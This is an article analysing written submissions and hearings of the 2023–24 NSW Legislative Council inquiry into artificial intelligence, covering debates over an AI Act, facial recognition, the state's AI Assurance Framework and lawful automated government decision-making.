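# Submissions to the NSW Legislative Council inquiry into artificial intelligence, 2023–24

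## The inquiry and who wrote to it

A committee of the New South Wales Legislative Council, the upper house of the state's parliament, held an inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) from June 2023 to July 2024. It heard witnesses on two days in March 2024 and published a report with 12 recommendations. People and organisations sent it 50 written submissions and one supplementary submission. The committee numbered the submissions, and most are public. Written within a year of ChatGPT's release, they record what universities, companies, unions, lawyers, watchdogs and campaigners wanted an Australian state to do about AI.

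A committee of this kind can only make recommendations, and changing a state statute takes a bill that passes both houses of parliament. Its members gather evidence, agree on a report and table it (formally present it to the house). The government had three months to respond to this report and could reject any part of it. The deadline is given in *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2024), the NSW Parliament media release that announced the tabling.

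### From self-referral to report

On 27 June 2023, Portfolio Committee No. 1 – Premier and Finance began the inquiry on its own initiative, a procedure that parliament calls self-referral. It announced the inquiry the next day. The chair, Jeremy Buckingham of the Legalise Cannabis Party, described AI as a technology "where failure to plan and to regulate is simply not an option" in the launch release, NSW Parliament's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023).

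Robert Borsak of the Shooters, Fishers and Farmers Party was deputy chair. Labor, which had won government three months earlier, held three of the seven full seats, too few to carry a report on its own votes. Its members were Sarah Kaine, Stephen Lawrence and Cameron Murphy. The Liberals held two seats, through Jacqui Munro and Chris Rath, and Abigail Boyd of the Greens joined as a participating member for this inquiry only. The membership list in NSW Parliament's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) shows that Murphy replaced Bob Nanva in August 2023 and Munro replaced Damien Tudehope in September.

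The same document lists fourteen terms of reference, lettered (a) to (n). They cover the spread of AI in the state and its effects on government services, social inclusion, human rights and democratic institutions. The item on work is the most detailed, with separate lines for earnings, job security, employment type, employment status, working patterns and skills. Other items cover whether existing state and federal law is adequate, measures taken by other jurisdictions, and the NSW Government's own AI policies. Those policies included the AI Assurance Framework, a self-assessment of AI risk that state agencies have had to complete since March 2022.

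The terms of reference had few or no items on some subjects that mattered a good deal to particular authors. Copyright was covered only by "intellectual property", one entry in a list of laws for the committee to check. Catastrophic harm from AI had no item, so anyone who wanted to raise it had to use the general heading of risks or the last item, "any other related matter".

Submissions closed on 20 October 2023, though the committee accepted some up to a week late. It held its hearings at Parliament House in Sydney on 8 and 11 March 2024. Research bodies, business groups and creators' organisations took up most of the first day. Educators, lawyers, rights bodies, watchdogs and senior public servants appeared on the second. The committee tabled its report on 25 July 2024.

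### What a state can decide

New South Wales controls only part of the law that bears on AI, because Australia is a federation. The Commonwealth, the national government, legislates on copyright, and federal law also governs most private-sector employment and how larger companies handle personal information. The state has most control over its own departments, public schools, public hospitals and police. Its Privacy and Personal Information Protection Act 1998 (PPIP Act) governs how state agencies handle personal information, and its Government Information (Public Access) Act 2009 (GIPA Act) is the state's freedom of information law. Both the state and the Commonwealth legislate on discrimination and consumer protection. Where valid federal and state laws conflict, the federal law prevails.

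Some submitters therefore asked for the state to lobby Canberra. The Australian Society of Authors (ASA), which had made a submission, later welcomed the committee's call for the NSW Government to press the federal government on copyright. The federal government had its own process under way, having published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI in June 2023, and several submitters wrote to both. State inquiries like this one were unusual. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to a later federal committee report lists only two state parliaments that had held one, those of New South Wales and South Australia, where a select committee reported in November 2023.

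### The authors

Appendix 1 of the committee's report lists the submissions. Thirty-five came from organisations, and one, number 48, came from the academics Darcy Allen, Chris Berg and Aaron Lane. Nine named individuals also made submissions. The committee suppressed the names of three other authors and kept two submissions confidential.

These authors either came forward themselves or answered an invitation, so they are not a representative sample of the NSW public. Both routes favour bodies with policy staff and a stake in the outcome. Submissions also represent different numbers of people. NSW Farmers (2023), for example, describes itself as Australia's largest state farming organisation and has a 60-member Executive Council to settle its policy, but its submission counts once, the same as a private citizen's. A tally of submissions for and against a new AI law would therefore be a poor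 guide to public opinion. The submissions are much better evidence of what each author was prepared to argue in late 2023, and on what grounds.

Even then, an author's standing agenda can take up much of a submission. NSW Farmers made ten recommendations, only two of which mention AI by name. The rest concern agricultural technology, investment, skills, data and regulation more generally, and the footnotes repeatedly cite the organisation's submissions to earlier inquiries. Its main complaint was about rural internet access. It cited an Australian Farm Institute estimate that full adoption of digital agriculture could raise the value of the country's farm production by about 25 per cent, or A$20.3 billion. It argued that farmers could not achieve this with slow and unreliable connections, and that existing state programs were too small and too slow to fix the problem.

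NSW Farmers saw promise in fruit-picking robots and self-driving farm machinery, partly as an answer to labour shortages. It noted that liability was unsettled when a machine acting on an AI system's decision causes damage that nobody foresaw, but it did not propose a rule. It cited an industry code of practice for autonomous field machinery as a model, asked both levels of government to consult industry on AI regulation, and backed a voluntary code on farm data. It reasoned that its members would not adopt these tools unless they trusted both the algorithms and the companies holding their data.

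The public works engineers had experience of building an AI system with government. The NSW and ACT division of the Institute of Public Works Engineering Australasia (IPWEA) represents people who plan and maintain roads and other public assets, many of them in local councils. Councils look after 167,000 kilometres of road in the state and are short of engineers. IPWEA NSW & ACT's *Inquiry into Artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) describes one response to this, in which vehicle-mounted cameras feed images to a machine learning algorithm that detects potholes and other defects and grades their severity. The institute was working with Transport for NSW on a platform called Asset AI, which would collect such data from vehicles already on the road, pick out the most dangerous defects and eventually predict how they would worsen. It said such detection systems had become cheaper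 than manual inspection, but it gave no figures and had a stake in the technology.

The engineers also took from the project an example of how AI can widen a gap between city and country. One system they knew of needed a minimum volume of data from passing vehicles, both to be accurate and to protect drivers' privacy. Busy metropolitan roads easily meet that minimum, but remote roads may not. IPWEA therefore wanted the AI Assurance Framework to consider whether a system would serve all communities. It thought the framework was working for Asset AI, but said that the government agency had led the assessment and had consulted the outside partners without properly involving them. It added that councils needed help to apply the framework.

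The engineers' requests went well beyond roads. Although they disclaimed legal expertise, they asked for legislation dealing directly with AI, either a new statute or amendments to existing ones. They also asked for a fund to retrain workers displaced by AI, though they expected few job losses in their own field. They wanted the state to support an independent AI Safety Commissioner, an idea they took from the Australian Human Rights Commission.

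Twilio's three-page *Artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) mostly describes the practices of the company, which sells cloud communications software to businesses. Twilio sorts AI products on a three-step "privacy ladder", according to whether a model uses data from one customer or several and whether the data identify individuals. It also gives the products labels in the style of food packaging. The company proposed no state law or policy, but this is weak evidence that it opposed such measures, because it also attached the submission it had made on the federal discussion paper.

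Submission 45 came from the Interactive Games and Entertainment Association (IGEA). IGEA says in *The Long Game* (2026), its later submission on federal arts policy, that it represents video game developers, publishers and distributors, as well as the makers of the main consoles and platforms. Two of its staff gave oral evidence on 8 March 2024, in a session with NSW Farmers.

Other authors focused mainly on AI or automation. Bello y Villarino and Weatherall (2023) wrote *Artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* for a national research centre on automated decision-making (ADM). ADM is the use of a technical system, with or without AI, to make or help make a decision that affects people. The only supplementary submission was Campaign for AI Safety's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in NSW* (2023). The campaign, a not-for-profit association with members in Australia and abroad,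 wants to stop the advancement of certain AI capabilities. Good Ancestors Policy (GAP), a policy group, urged the committee to treat the dangers of AI as a high priority. On *NSW AI Inquiry*, a web page about its submission, GAP says it worries that the prospect of economic growth could cloud a government's judgement when the time comes to regulate.

The table sorts 26 of the 35 organisations by type, together with the three academics.

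| Type of author | Authors |
|---|---|
| Universities and research bodies | University of Sydney; UNSW Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation; ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society; CSIRO (the national science agency); Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering; Allen, Berg and Lane |
| Industry | Tech Council of Australia; Business Council of Australia; Meta; Twilio; IGEA; NSW Farmers; IPWEA NSW & ACT |
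| Unions | NSW Teachers Federation |
| Creators' bodies | Australian Writers' Guild; ASA; Australian Copyright Council; APRA AMCOS (music rights) |
| Lawyers and privacy specialists | Law Society of NSW; NSW Bar Association |
| AI safety groups | Campaign for AI Safety; GAP |
| Government bodies and watchdogs | NSW Government; NSW Productivity Commission; Information and Privacy Commission; NSW Ombudsman; Independent Commission Against Corruption |

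### Submitters and witnesses

Some of the people who wrote to the committee also spoke to it. NSW Parliament's *Hearing Schedule* (2024) for 8 March and its *Hearing Schedule* (2024) for 11 March give a submission number beside each witness linked to a submission. Together, they match witnesses to 21 of the 50 submissions. The match is sometimes inexact. For example, Lane appeared for submission 48 with Jason Potts, a colleague at RMIT University's Blockchain Innovation Hub who was not one of its authors.

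The Australian Human Rights Commission, the NSW Council for Civil Liberties and the Human Technology Institute, a research institute at the University of Technology Sydney, are prominent voices on rights and technology. They gave oral evidence to the committee but are not on the published list of submissions, so a dash appears in place of their submission numbers. Some written submissions, such as the one from the public works engineers, referred to the Human Rights Commission's earlier work. The Australian Industry Group, an employers' association, also gave oral evidence and has no submission number.

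Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sent a submission but declined to appear, so the committee could not question it at a hearing. IPWEA NSW & ACT offered to discuss its submission at a hearing but is on neither hearing schedule. The schedules list nobody as a private citizen and include no AI safety groups. Those groups made their case about severe harm in writing, and committee members never questioned them about it at a public hearing.

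## Whether existing law was enough

Australia had no AI Act when the committee took submissions. It relied on technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct or harm whatever technology people use. For example, a company that breaks privacy, consumer or discrimination law with an AI system can be liable. Submitters disagreed about how much these laws failed to cover and whether a new AI statute should cover the rest.

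### The case for existing law

The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, argued most firmly that the necessary laws already existed. It sent the committee a short letter and a copy of *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), its submission to the federal government's consultation. It wrote that if conduct is bad enough to legislate against, "the harm should be the focus, not just the AI version of it".

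The Council applied this to a federal suggestion that people should receive a notice whenever AI materially affects them. It reasoned that a flawed decision is flawed whether a person or a machine made it, so the notice would not obviously help anyone seek redress. As AI spread, people would also receive so many notices that they would ignore them, as they do with cookie banners.

The Council then considered a hard case for existing law: generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a prompt. It argued that privacy and discrimination law cover problems in the training data, criminal and online safety law cover users who try to generate illegal material, and privacy and consumer law cover the system's output. This shows that some law applies at each stage, but it is weaker evidence that the law works well, because the Council did not test any of these statutes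 against a particular case.

The Council thought a single AI Act would create overlapping and conflicting duties because industries use AI for such different purposes. It pointed to the draft risk categories in the federal discussion paper, which put automated vehicles in the high-risk group although mines and farms had run them safely off public roads for years. The categories also seemed to require training or an explanation for people playing chess against a computer.

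The Council also warned that unclear rules were driving investment away. It complained just as strongly that businesses could not tell how Australia's existing laws applied to AI, so leaving the law alone would not remove the uncertainty. It called for urgent guidance, written by short-term taskforces of regulators, companies and academics.

The Tech Council of Australia (2023), with more than 160 member companies, opposed both an AI Act and an AI regulator. It compared AI to manufacturing, which also covers a huge range of products and has no single Act. Medicines and food have specialist regulators, and the Tech Council feared that an AI regulator would draw expertise away from such bodies. But manufactured goods are also subject to general product safety law, as the Tech Council itself mentioned, so the comparison leaves room for some general rules on AI.

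The Tech Council opposed an AI Act, but it said the law did not make clear who is responsible when several companies develop, supply and deploy one AI system. It also called privacy and copyright law outdated, and supported reform wherever there were "genuine gaps". The Tech Council cited the national medicines regulator's guidance on medical software as a sign that regulators were already clarifying the rules, but the Business Council said the regulator had explicitly left AI out of that guidance.

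Business NSW (2023), which has almost 50,000 member businesses, asked for new or amended national rules that would keep AI ethical and secure without hampering innovation. In its survey from the second quarter of 2023, 58.6 per cent of businesses were at least somewhat receptive to using AI and 18.4 per cent were completely unreceptive. Business NSW suggested cost, complexity and lack of knowledge as possible reasons for the reluctance. It did not list legal uncertainty, so the survey does little to support the Business Council's warning about investment.

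The NSW Productivity Commission (now the NSW Productivity and Equality Commission), the state's economic adviser, took a broad position between these concerns. On its web page about the submission, it describes its proposals as governance reforms to balance innovation, public trust and ethical safeguards.

### Gaps in the law

The UNSW Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation (2023) agreed with the business groups that AI is usually the wrong thing to regulate, but it found gaps in five areas of law. It wrote the submission with a UNSW Business School research group whose main outside funder was Google.

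The Hub argued that regulating a technology by name makes sense only when the problem comes from that technology. It noted that Australia banned particular techniques for producing human clones because a ban on clones themselves would have covered identical twins. But the harms people associate with AI are rarely tied to one technique. The Hub pointed to Robodebt, a federal scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money. Robodebt relied on a fixed rule that averaged people's income, so a law confined to AI systems might not cover a similar scheme. Legal definitions of AI also go out of date as the technology changes.

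One of the clearest gaps the Hub identified was in discrimination law. Legislators wrote it mainly with human prejudice in mind, and one of its tests is whether an organisation has imposed a "requirement or condition" that disadvantages a group. A machine learning model that ranks job applicants may never require anyone to be male but still give weight to many facts that correlate with being male. If an employer deletes gender from the data, the results can still be skewed, and the employer then lacks the information needed to detect the skew. If someone identifies a condition, the employer can argue that it was reasonable because the tool is generally useful.

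The Hub wanted the law to set out when organisations must test data-driven decisions for discriminatory results. The Business Council had noticed that such tests can require data on disability, political opinion or medical conditions, which privacy law restricts and which companies can lose in a breach. A duty to test would therefore need rules on who may hold the data.

Administrative law, which governs official decisions, had a different problem. Many federal statutes let a computer program make a decision and treat the result as the official's own. Some also provide for a certificate that the system was "functioning correctly". Such a certificate suits a program that either meets its specification or does not, but an AI system can work as designed and still be wrong in a known share of cases. The Allens Hub knew of no NSW statute that treated a computer's output as an official's decision,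 but it wanted any such law to require testing and explanations.

The Hub also found that the PPIP Act did not clearly protect information that singles out a person without naming them. The fifth area, intellectual property, was outside the state's control.

The Hub's most developed example was digital consumer manipulation, in which a business combines data about individual customers with research on behaviour to exploit their biases, emotions or vulnerabilities. An insurer, for instance, might record how long a customer spends reading the terms and which websites they visited beforehand. It could then use a model to infer whether the customer is likely to shop around, and quote a higher price if not. The Hub cited regulators' evidence that some insurers in Europe, the UK and the US consider willingness to pay when they set prices. AI also lets businesses cheaply test thousands of web page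 designs and tailor the most effective ones to small groups of customers.

Australian consumer law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct, but an inflated quote does not have to contain a false statement. To address this, the Hub proposed a general ban on unfair trading practices. The ban would cover manipulation by AI without mentioning AI, as well as subscriptions that companies deliberately make hard to cancel.

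The Hub did accept a few rules aimed at particular technologies. It gave mass biometric identification and weapons that kill without a human decision as cases where the technology itself is the problem. It also suggested banning AI as the main decision-maker in some settings, including the use of lethal force.

The Law Society of NSW, the solicitors' professional body, pressed for harmonised rules. Its president, Brett McGrath, said in a media release that under such rules people should know when and how automated decisions significantly affect their human rights, and why a system has singled them out for different treatment (Law Society of New South Wales, 2024).

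### The Bar Association's two steps

The NSW Bar Association (2023), which represents barristers, wanted the state to start with prohibitions. It asked the government to identify uses of AI so harmful that a general AI law should ban them, then to conduct a regulatory gap analysis. The analysis would check how existing statutes apply to AI, where they need amending and where new law is needed. The Association proposed to ban five practices:

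- AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and cause significant harm, or are likely to
- AI systems that exploit a group's vulnerability, such as age or disability, with the same result
- social scoring by public authorities, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality and treating them worse as a result
- facial recognition and other biometric technology in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, or where the risk to human rights is high
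- AI that replaces or supplements judicial discretion, or other evaluative decisions affecting individual liberty

It adapted all but the last from the European Union's draft AI Act, and called for a moratorium on all five until parliament had legislated. Its main reason was that abuses can flourish in what it called the "frontier" period, before the public and regulators recognise them. It cited website cookies and social networks as examples of how long that period can last. It also argued that the states could agree on a short list of bans more easily than on matching amendments to dozens of statutes.

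This proposal was much smaller than the comprehensive Act the business groups feared, but some of it would still overlap with existing law. The Bar Association defended the ban on manipulation by saying that it can be hard to establish whether someone selling or using an AI system is acting "in trade or commerce", as consumer protection law often requires.

The Association overstated what its plan would have done about Robodebt. It called the scheme AI-powered and thought an AI law would probably have stopped the scheme for failing basic requirements of transparency, privacy and fairness. None of the Association's five proposed prohibitions sets such requirements, and none clearly covers Robodebt's averaging of income. The Association also drew on an EU definition of AI that negotiators had narrowed to exclude simple software. The Allens Hub interpreted Robodebt better, as a warning about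 automation in general.

The barristers made an original suggestion about definitions, which was that the law should presume a system is AI if its seller markets it as AI. Sellers could not then advertise a product as AI and tell a regulator that it wasn't. The rule would not cover systems that agencies build for themselves and never advertise.

The Association tried out the gap analysis, the more practical part of the plan, on two subjects. One was barristers' own use of chatbots. The Association listed the professional rules, compared them with known faults such as invented sources, and decided that no new law was needed. Instead, it issued guidelines in July 2023, which it has since replaced with the NSW Bar Association's *Guidelines on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by NSW Barristers* (2025).

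The Association reached the opposite answer for health records. State law requires organisations that collect health information to tell patients certain things. That duty might not apply to a subcontractor that uses AI on records it did not collect. AI also makes it easier to link supposedly anonymous records back to individuals. The Association concluded that the statute probably needed amending, though it called this a preliminary view and wanted advice from health and privacy experts.

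### Copying the European Union

The EU's AI Act was still under negotiation in 2023, and submitters used it as the main model to follow or avoid. The Business Council objected to it over cost and competitiveness. It said companies had already kept products out of Europe because of uncertain rules, but it did not name the companies. It also cited a review of research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as evidence that such rules hurt innovation, competition and jobs, especially in smaller firms.

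The GDPR is itself a broadly technology-neutral law, so its costs are weak evidence that technology-specific law is worse. The Council could offer only forecasts for the AI Act.

Bello y Villarino and Weatherall, writing for the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, objected instead that the EU Act relies on certification bodies that Australia lacks. In the EU, some high-risk systems need an outside body's assessment before they go on sale. If Australia copied only the Act's text, it would impose a duty without the institutions to check compliance. A government could meet this objection by building those institutions, but that would not answer the Business Council's objection and might even raise the cost.

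Neither objection is a strong argument against what the Bar Association borrowed from the EU, a list of banned practices that does not depend on certification. The Association left it to parliament to decide whether to regulate high-risk systems as well. The Allens Hub preferred a Swiss position paper that recommended selective changes to existing laws instead of a general AI law.

### AI in courts

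The Bar Association itself added the ban on AI in judicial decisions to the EU list. It argued that when the law gives a judge a discretion, the judge must exercise it and cannot hand it to software or another person. AI could also hide the reasoning that open justice requires a court to show. If the only evidence that an offender pledged loyalty to a terrorist group were remote hearsay, a judge would give it little weight, but a risk tool might count it in full.

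The Association's main local example was VERA-2R, a tool for assessing the risk of violent extremism. NSW courts must consider its results when they decide whether to detain or supervise certain terrorism offenders after their sentences end. The submission cited two academics who had found the tool's predictions no better than chance.

In written answers to the committee in April 2024, however, the Bar Association said it did not understand VERA-2R to involve AI, because a person can do the calculation by hand. The proposed ban would therefore not cover the NSW tool that the submission criticised in most detail.

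The same answers suggest that a ban on replacing judges would change little. The Association knew of no Australian court that used AI to replace or supplement a judge's decision, and doubted that doing so would be lawful. Statutes give these decisions to judges, the constitution may require a human judge in federal matters, and an appeal court could struggle to find the real reasons for a machine's decision.

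A ban on supplementing judges with AI would do more. The state's Judicial Commission was developing a tool called Bail Assistant, which a former chief justice had described in 2021 as a machine learning system that could predict likely outcomes from past bail decisions. He presented it only as a guide for judicial officers, but a guide can still heavily influence a decision. The Association did not object to AI that helps people take part in a hearing, and recommended exploring live captions and other aids for people with disabilities.

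The Allens Hub distrusted a general AI Act but also supported this particular ban, because it wanted formal dispute resolution to keep its human judges and juries. The courts later made their own rules without waiting for a statute, and these restrictions on AI in the state's legal system took effect in February 2025. ABC News' *NSW Chief Justice Warns of Artificial Intelligence Use in State's Legal System* (2025) covered Chief Justice Andrew Bell's concerns just before the restrictions began.

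### Police facial recognition

The Bar Association argued that the state's surveillance devices law and the federal law on intercepting communications were both inadequate for facial recognition, which turns the geometry of a face into a digital template and searches a database for similar templates. It cited reports that NSW police had used Clearview AI, a company whose database came from social media images. The association wanted to prohibit the use of facial recognition in criminal investigation and law enforcement until parliament had passed rules to make it accurate, transparent, effective and proportionate.

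Some of its evidence on accuracy was weaker than it looked. It cited a study in which the London police's system was verifiably accurate in only 19 per cent of cases, but some of the matches that could not be verified may have been correct. As evidence of racial and gender bias, it cited research including *Gender Shades*, which tested software that classifies faces as male or female. Police use facial recognition for a different task, matching one face to another.

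In oral questions on 11 March 2024, Greens member Abigail Boyd said facial recognition had generated hundreds of leads for NSW police, and that she had learned at an earlier parliamentary hearing that nobody had tested the system for racial bias. She was told there that this was not a problem, because a match was never the only evidence for a charge.

The Bar Association's written reply was more cautious than its submission. The association did not know which software the police used, and knew of no study that conclusively proved or disproved a systematic racial flaw. It argued that the effect of an error depends on how police use the match. A false match could put an innocent person under surveillance during an investigation, lead to a search at the gate of a public event, or contribute to a wrongful conviction if used as evidence in court.

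This reply also shows a gap in the police argument. Officers can search or arrest someone without a warrant if they suspect certain matters on reasonable grounds, and the Association asked whether police might use a match as grounds for that suspicion. If so, a person could be harmed long before anyone considered a charge.

The Australian Human Rights Commission called for a moratorium in its oral evidence, as it had in a 2021 report. The Allens Hub accepted technology-specific rules for mass biometric identification and wanted police to publish more about the systems they use, while allowing for some operational secrecy. The Tech Council listed inappropriate facial recognition among the risks of AI and said that AI carries different risks in policing than in a company's internal operations. It favoured stronger oversight within the existing framework.

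The Business Council did not discuss police use. Its principle would direct attention to wrongful searches and arrests, whatever their cause. That would help someone police had stopped because of a false match, but it would do less about police scanning everyone else in the crowd. The case for a rule about the technology itself is therefore strong here.

Although the Bar Association proposed a ban, it suggested elsewhere in its submission that tightly controlled use might be justified to find missing persons or to "locate known criminals or terrorist suspects". Much police work could fit that description, so the ban's effect would depend on how parliament drafted the exceptions.

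### What the committee adopted

The committee recommended the regulatory gap analysis that the Bar Association had proposed as a second step, but not the list of prohibited practices it had proposed as the first. Submitters who disagreed about an AI Act could all accept a gap analysis, since the Tech Council wanted regulators to identify gaps and the Allens Hub had called for a full audit of the laws that apply in the state. But the recommendation delays new restrictions on facial recognition, because a gap analysis alone imposes none. The Bar had proposed its moratorium to cover the period before new laws were ready.

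National policy later moved towards the business groups' position. The federal government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead of proposing a single AI Act. The Business Council of Australia welcomed the plan in *National AI Plan an important step forward*.

The NSW government introduced a narrower law, the Digital Work Systems Bill, to regulate AI, algorithms and automation at work. The Tech Council warned that the bill could limit business innovation, according to the Australian Financial Review's *NSW AI Laws* (2025). Two years earlier, the Tech Council had supported targeted reform where there were genuine gaps in existing law, but without specifying who would decide which gaps qualified.

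## How government agencies should use AI

To make its case for AI, the NSW Government told the committee about systems its agencies had already built. These included roadside cameras that detect drivers holding phones, and a hospital dashboard that flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each case, software checks more images or records than staff could, and a person acts on what it finds.

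The NSW Ombudsman investigates complaints about government agencies and councils. Its *Submission to Portfolio Committee No. 1* (2023) listed other projects that agencies had announced. One health district had tried using a camera to measure patients' heart rate, blood pressure, pain and anxiety during video appointments, from changes in the light reflected by blood moving under the skin. Another project would identify litter in stormwater drains before it reached Sydney Harbour. At Wollongong station, a trial used AI to judge from CCTV how likely violence was, and checked the results against Sydney Trains' incident records. The check could not settle every case, because an alert with no matching record might be a false alarm or an unreported incident.

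The list also included a tool that uses prison records to estimate how likely a domestic violence offender in custody is to reoffend. A wrong estimate could change how the prison system treats someone, which is more serious than a mistake by the litter system that might send a cleaner to the wrong drain. The Ombudsman cautioned that agencies may have trialled some of these systems without keeping them.

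### How the AI Assurance Framework worked

The government's AI ethics policy sets five principles for agencies: community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. From March 2022, agencies had to check their AI systems against these principles by completing the AI Assurance Framework.

An agency first assessed its own project by rating the harm the system might do, recording how it would reduce each risk, and rating the risk that would remain. If the remaining risk was mid-range or higher, the agency had to send its assessment to the AI Review Committee, a separate advisory panel. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework*, a law firm's guide to the framework's original version, AI projects worth more than A$5 million also went to the panel. An agency could reject the panel's recommendations but was expected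 to record its reasons.

The A$5 million threshold caused confusion. The Ombudsman understood it as one of three ways for an AI project to come under the framework, along with receiving money from the state's Digital Restart Fund and having a remaining risk of mid-range or higher. But the last cannot work as an entry test, because an agency has to apply the framework to find out how much risk remains.

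The NSW Department of Customer Service, which is in charge of the framework, described it differently. Its *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024) clarified oral evidence about the threshold from one of its officials, Laura Christie. The department wrote that projects above A$5 million, or with Digital Restart Fund money, went through the state's separate checks on technology spending, which it was trying to combine with the AI framework. Agencies still had to apply the framework themselves to cheaper projects and to systems already in operation. The framework was optional for councils.

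Much therefore depended on agencies rating the risk of their own projects honestly and competently. An agency that underrated the risk of a small project would never have to show the panel its assessment.

### The Ombudsman's objections

Nineteen months after the framework became compulsory, the Ombudsman could find no public information on whether agencies were complying, including how many had adopted the ethics principles, how many had completed an assessment, and how many had sent one to the panel. The Ombudsman told the committee it would need these figures to judge whether the government's policy worked.

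When Abigail Boyd asked whether police had simply assessed their own facial recognition system and declared it safe, the NSW Department of Customer Service suggested that she ask the police.

The Ombudsman also pointed out that the framework was a policy whose stated purpose was to "assist" agencies, and that it covered only AI. Some automated decision-making systems follow fixed rules and contain no AI, so an agency could automate a decision about someone's money or housing without completing an assessment.

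In oral evidence on 11 March 2024, the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, added that the framework applied only to new projects and let agencies treat a legal decision as an IT project. In written answers, the department contradicted the first claim but did not address the second. The second was more serious because an agency could score well on fairness, privacy and security without asking a lawyer whether the law allowed a machine to make the decision.

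### Whether a machine can make an official's decision

Parliament usually gives a power to a particular official. For example, if a statute says that a commissioner "may" cancel a licence, the commissioner must consider whether to do so. Officials can use computers to help, and can often delegate the power to their staff, but a computer program is not a member of staff. If no person considers the matter, it is debatable whether anyone has made a decision.

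In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court considered whether the tax office had made a decision when it sent a taxpayer a computer-generated letter that appeared to release him from interest on his tax debt. Two of the three judges held that it had not, because a decision generally requires a mental process and no official had gone through one. The third judge warned that officials could then disown messages their own systems had sent.

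Some federal statutes treat a computer's output as the official's decision, but the Allens Hub knew of no NSW equivalent. State agencies that automate decisions therefore have to rely on what a court might read into statutes that mention only people.

Revenue NSW, which collects unpaid fines for the state, can issue a garnishee order to make a bank hand over money from a debtor's account. In a 2021 report attached to its submission, the NSW Ombudsman found that the agency had automated these orders unlawfully. Revenue NSW changed the system several times in response to the Ombudsman's concerns and to legal opinions. In October 2023 the Ombudsman was still investigating whether the system had been legal at any time since 2016, including in the form then in use.

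The Ombudsman warned that adding a human approver may not be enough to fix such a system. If a statute requires an official to weigh a debtor's circumstances, an official who approves a long list of orders without looking at those circumstances has not met the requirement.

Robodebt had a different legal fault. Under the law, most welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the federal scheme took annual income from tax records and averaged it over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed unemployment payments for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. They would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which they had truthfully reported no income, and so to owe money back.

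Robodebt's income averaging would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it by hand. Automation made the damage worse because it let the government repeat one legal mistake on a huge scale. Requiring a human to make each decision might have slowed the scheme, but it would not have made the averaging lawful.

The Ombudsman wanted agencies to deal with both problems before building anything. It recommended that they first put lawyers and policymakers on the project team alongside the technical staff. Agencies should then decide what staff will do and how much of the process to automate, and plan how to tell people about the system and give reasons for its decisions. They should test the system before launch and regularly afterwards. If the legal position is doubtful, they should consider asking parliament to authorise the automation expressly.

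The main advantage of express authorisation is that parliament could debate whether a particular decision is suitable for a machine, and could set conditions. The Ombudsman suggested conditions such as minimum accuracy standards, an independent legal audit before launch and a right to an internal review. The process could take a long time, since parliament might have to amend many statutes, some of them for routine calculations that nobody disputes. The Ombudsman raised the possibility of requiring express authorisation but did not insist on it for every system.

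The Ombudsman also noted that agencies had no legal duty to tell people whether a decision about them was automated. The Business Council had dismissed such notices, arguing that a flawed decision is flawed whoever makes it. That argument is reasonable for companies but much weaker for government agencies. A garnishee order can be unlawful because no official considered it, and a debtor who does not know that a computer issued the order has no reason to raise the point.

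Even where the law is clear, somebody has to answer for the result. The Ombudsman disliked the phrase "responsible AI" because software cannot be responsible for anything, and wanted any rules to identify the people who are. According to NSW Parliament's transcript, Stefan Hajkowicz of CSIRO took a similar view in oral evidence on 8 March 2024. He gave the example of Air Canada, which was held responsible for giving customers incorrect information about fares even though it blamed its chatbot.

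The Ombudsman could not have overseen government agencies' use of AI alone. It said that ombudsman offices lacked the technical skills and resources to examine AI systems closely. It also has no power over the police or privacy complaints, so it could not have investigated whether police tested their facial recognition for bias.

### Counting the systems

Nobody had a full list of the automated systems that NSW agencies were using. The Ombudsman began a project to map them in January 2023, and the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society carried out the study, finishing in March 2024. The committee received the study as a document tendered at a hearing, separate from the centre's own submission.

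The study covered all ADM, whether or not it involved AI, including systems that agencies were still planning. All the state's departments supported it. The Ombudsman did not use its powers to compel answers and did not aim to judge whether any system was lawful. This probably made agencies more willing to take part, but it also meant the results depended on what they chose to report and what they recognised as ADM.

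InnovationAus' *NSW Government to Explore Central AI Office* (2024) reported almost 200 ADM systems in the NSW public sector. The true number may be higher, because agencies could easily have overlooked older systems that staff no longer think of as automated.

### Privacy, disclosure and corruption

Salinger Consulting's *Submission ~ Inquiry into AI in NSW* made the most detailed case for changing the state's privacy law, the PPIP Act. The firm, which trades as Salinger Privacy, called the Act's definition of personal information outdated and wanted the Act to define consent. It also asked for specific rules on the use of personal information in automated decision-making. Finally, it wanted a test of whether an agency's collection, use or disclosure of information is "fair and reasonable", which an agency could fail even if the person had consented.

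Under Salinger's plan, agencies would have to assess the effect on privacy before any inherently high-risk activity, including all use of AI and automated decision-making. This would cover the simpler automated systems that the AI Assurance Framework missed. The Privacy Commissioner, who oversees the Act, would be able to veto projects. That would have been a large change, because the AI Review Committee could only advise agencies.

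Salinger also wanted stronger remedies for people whose information an agency had misused. It proposed raising the Act's A$40,000 cap on the compensation that the state's civil and administrative tribunal can award. It also proposed giving the tribunal an explicit power to order algorithmic disgorgement, the deletion of a model or algorithm built with unlawfully obtained data. The committee's report attributed this power to the Privacy Commissioner, but the submission asked for the tribunal to have it.

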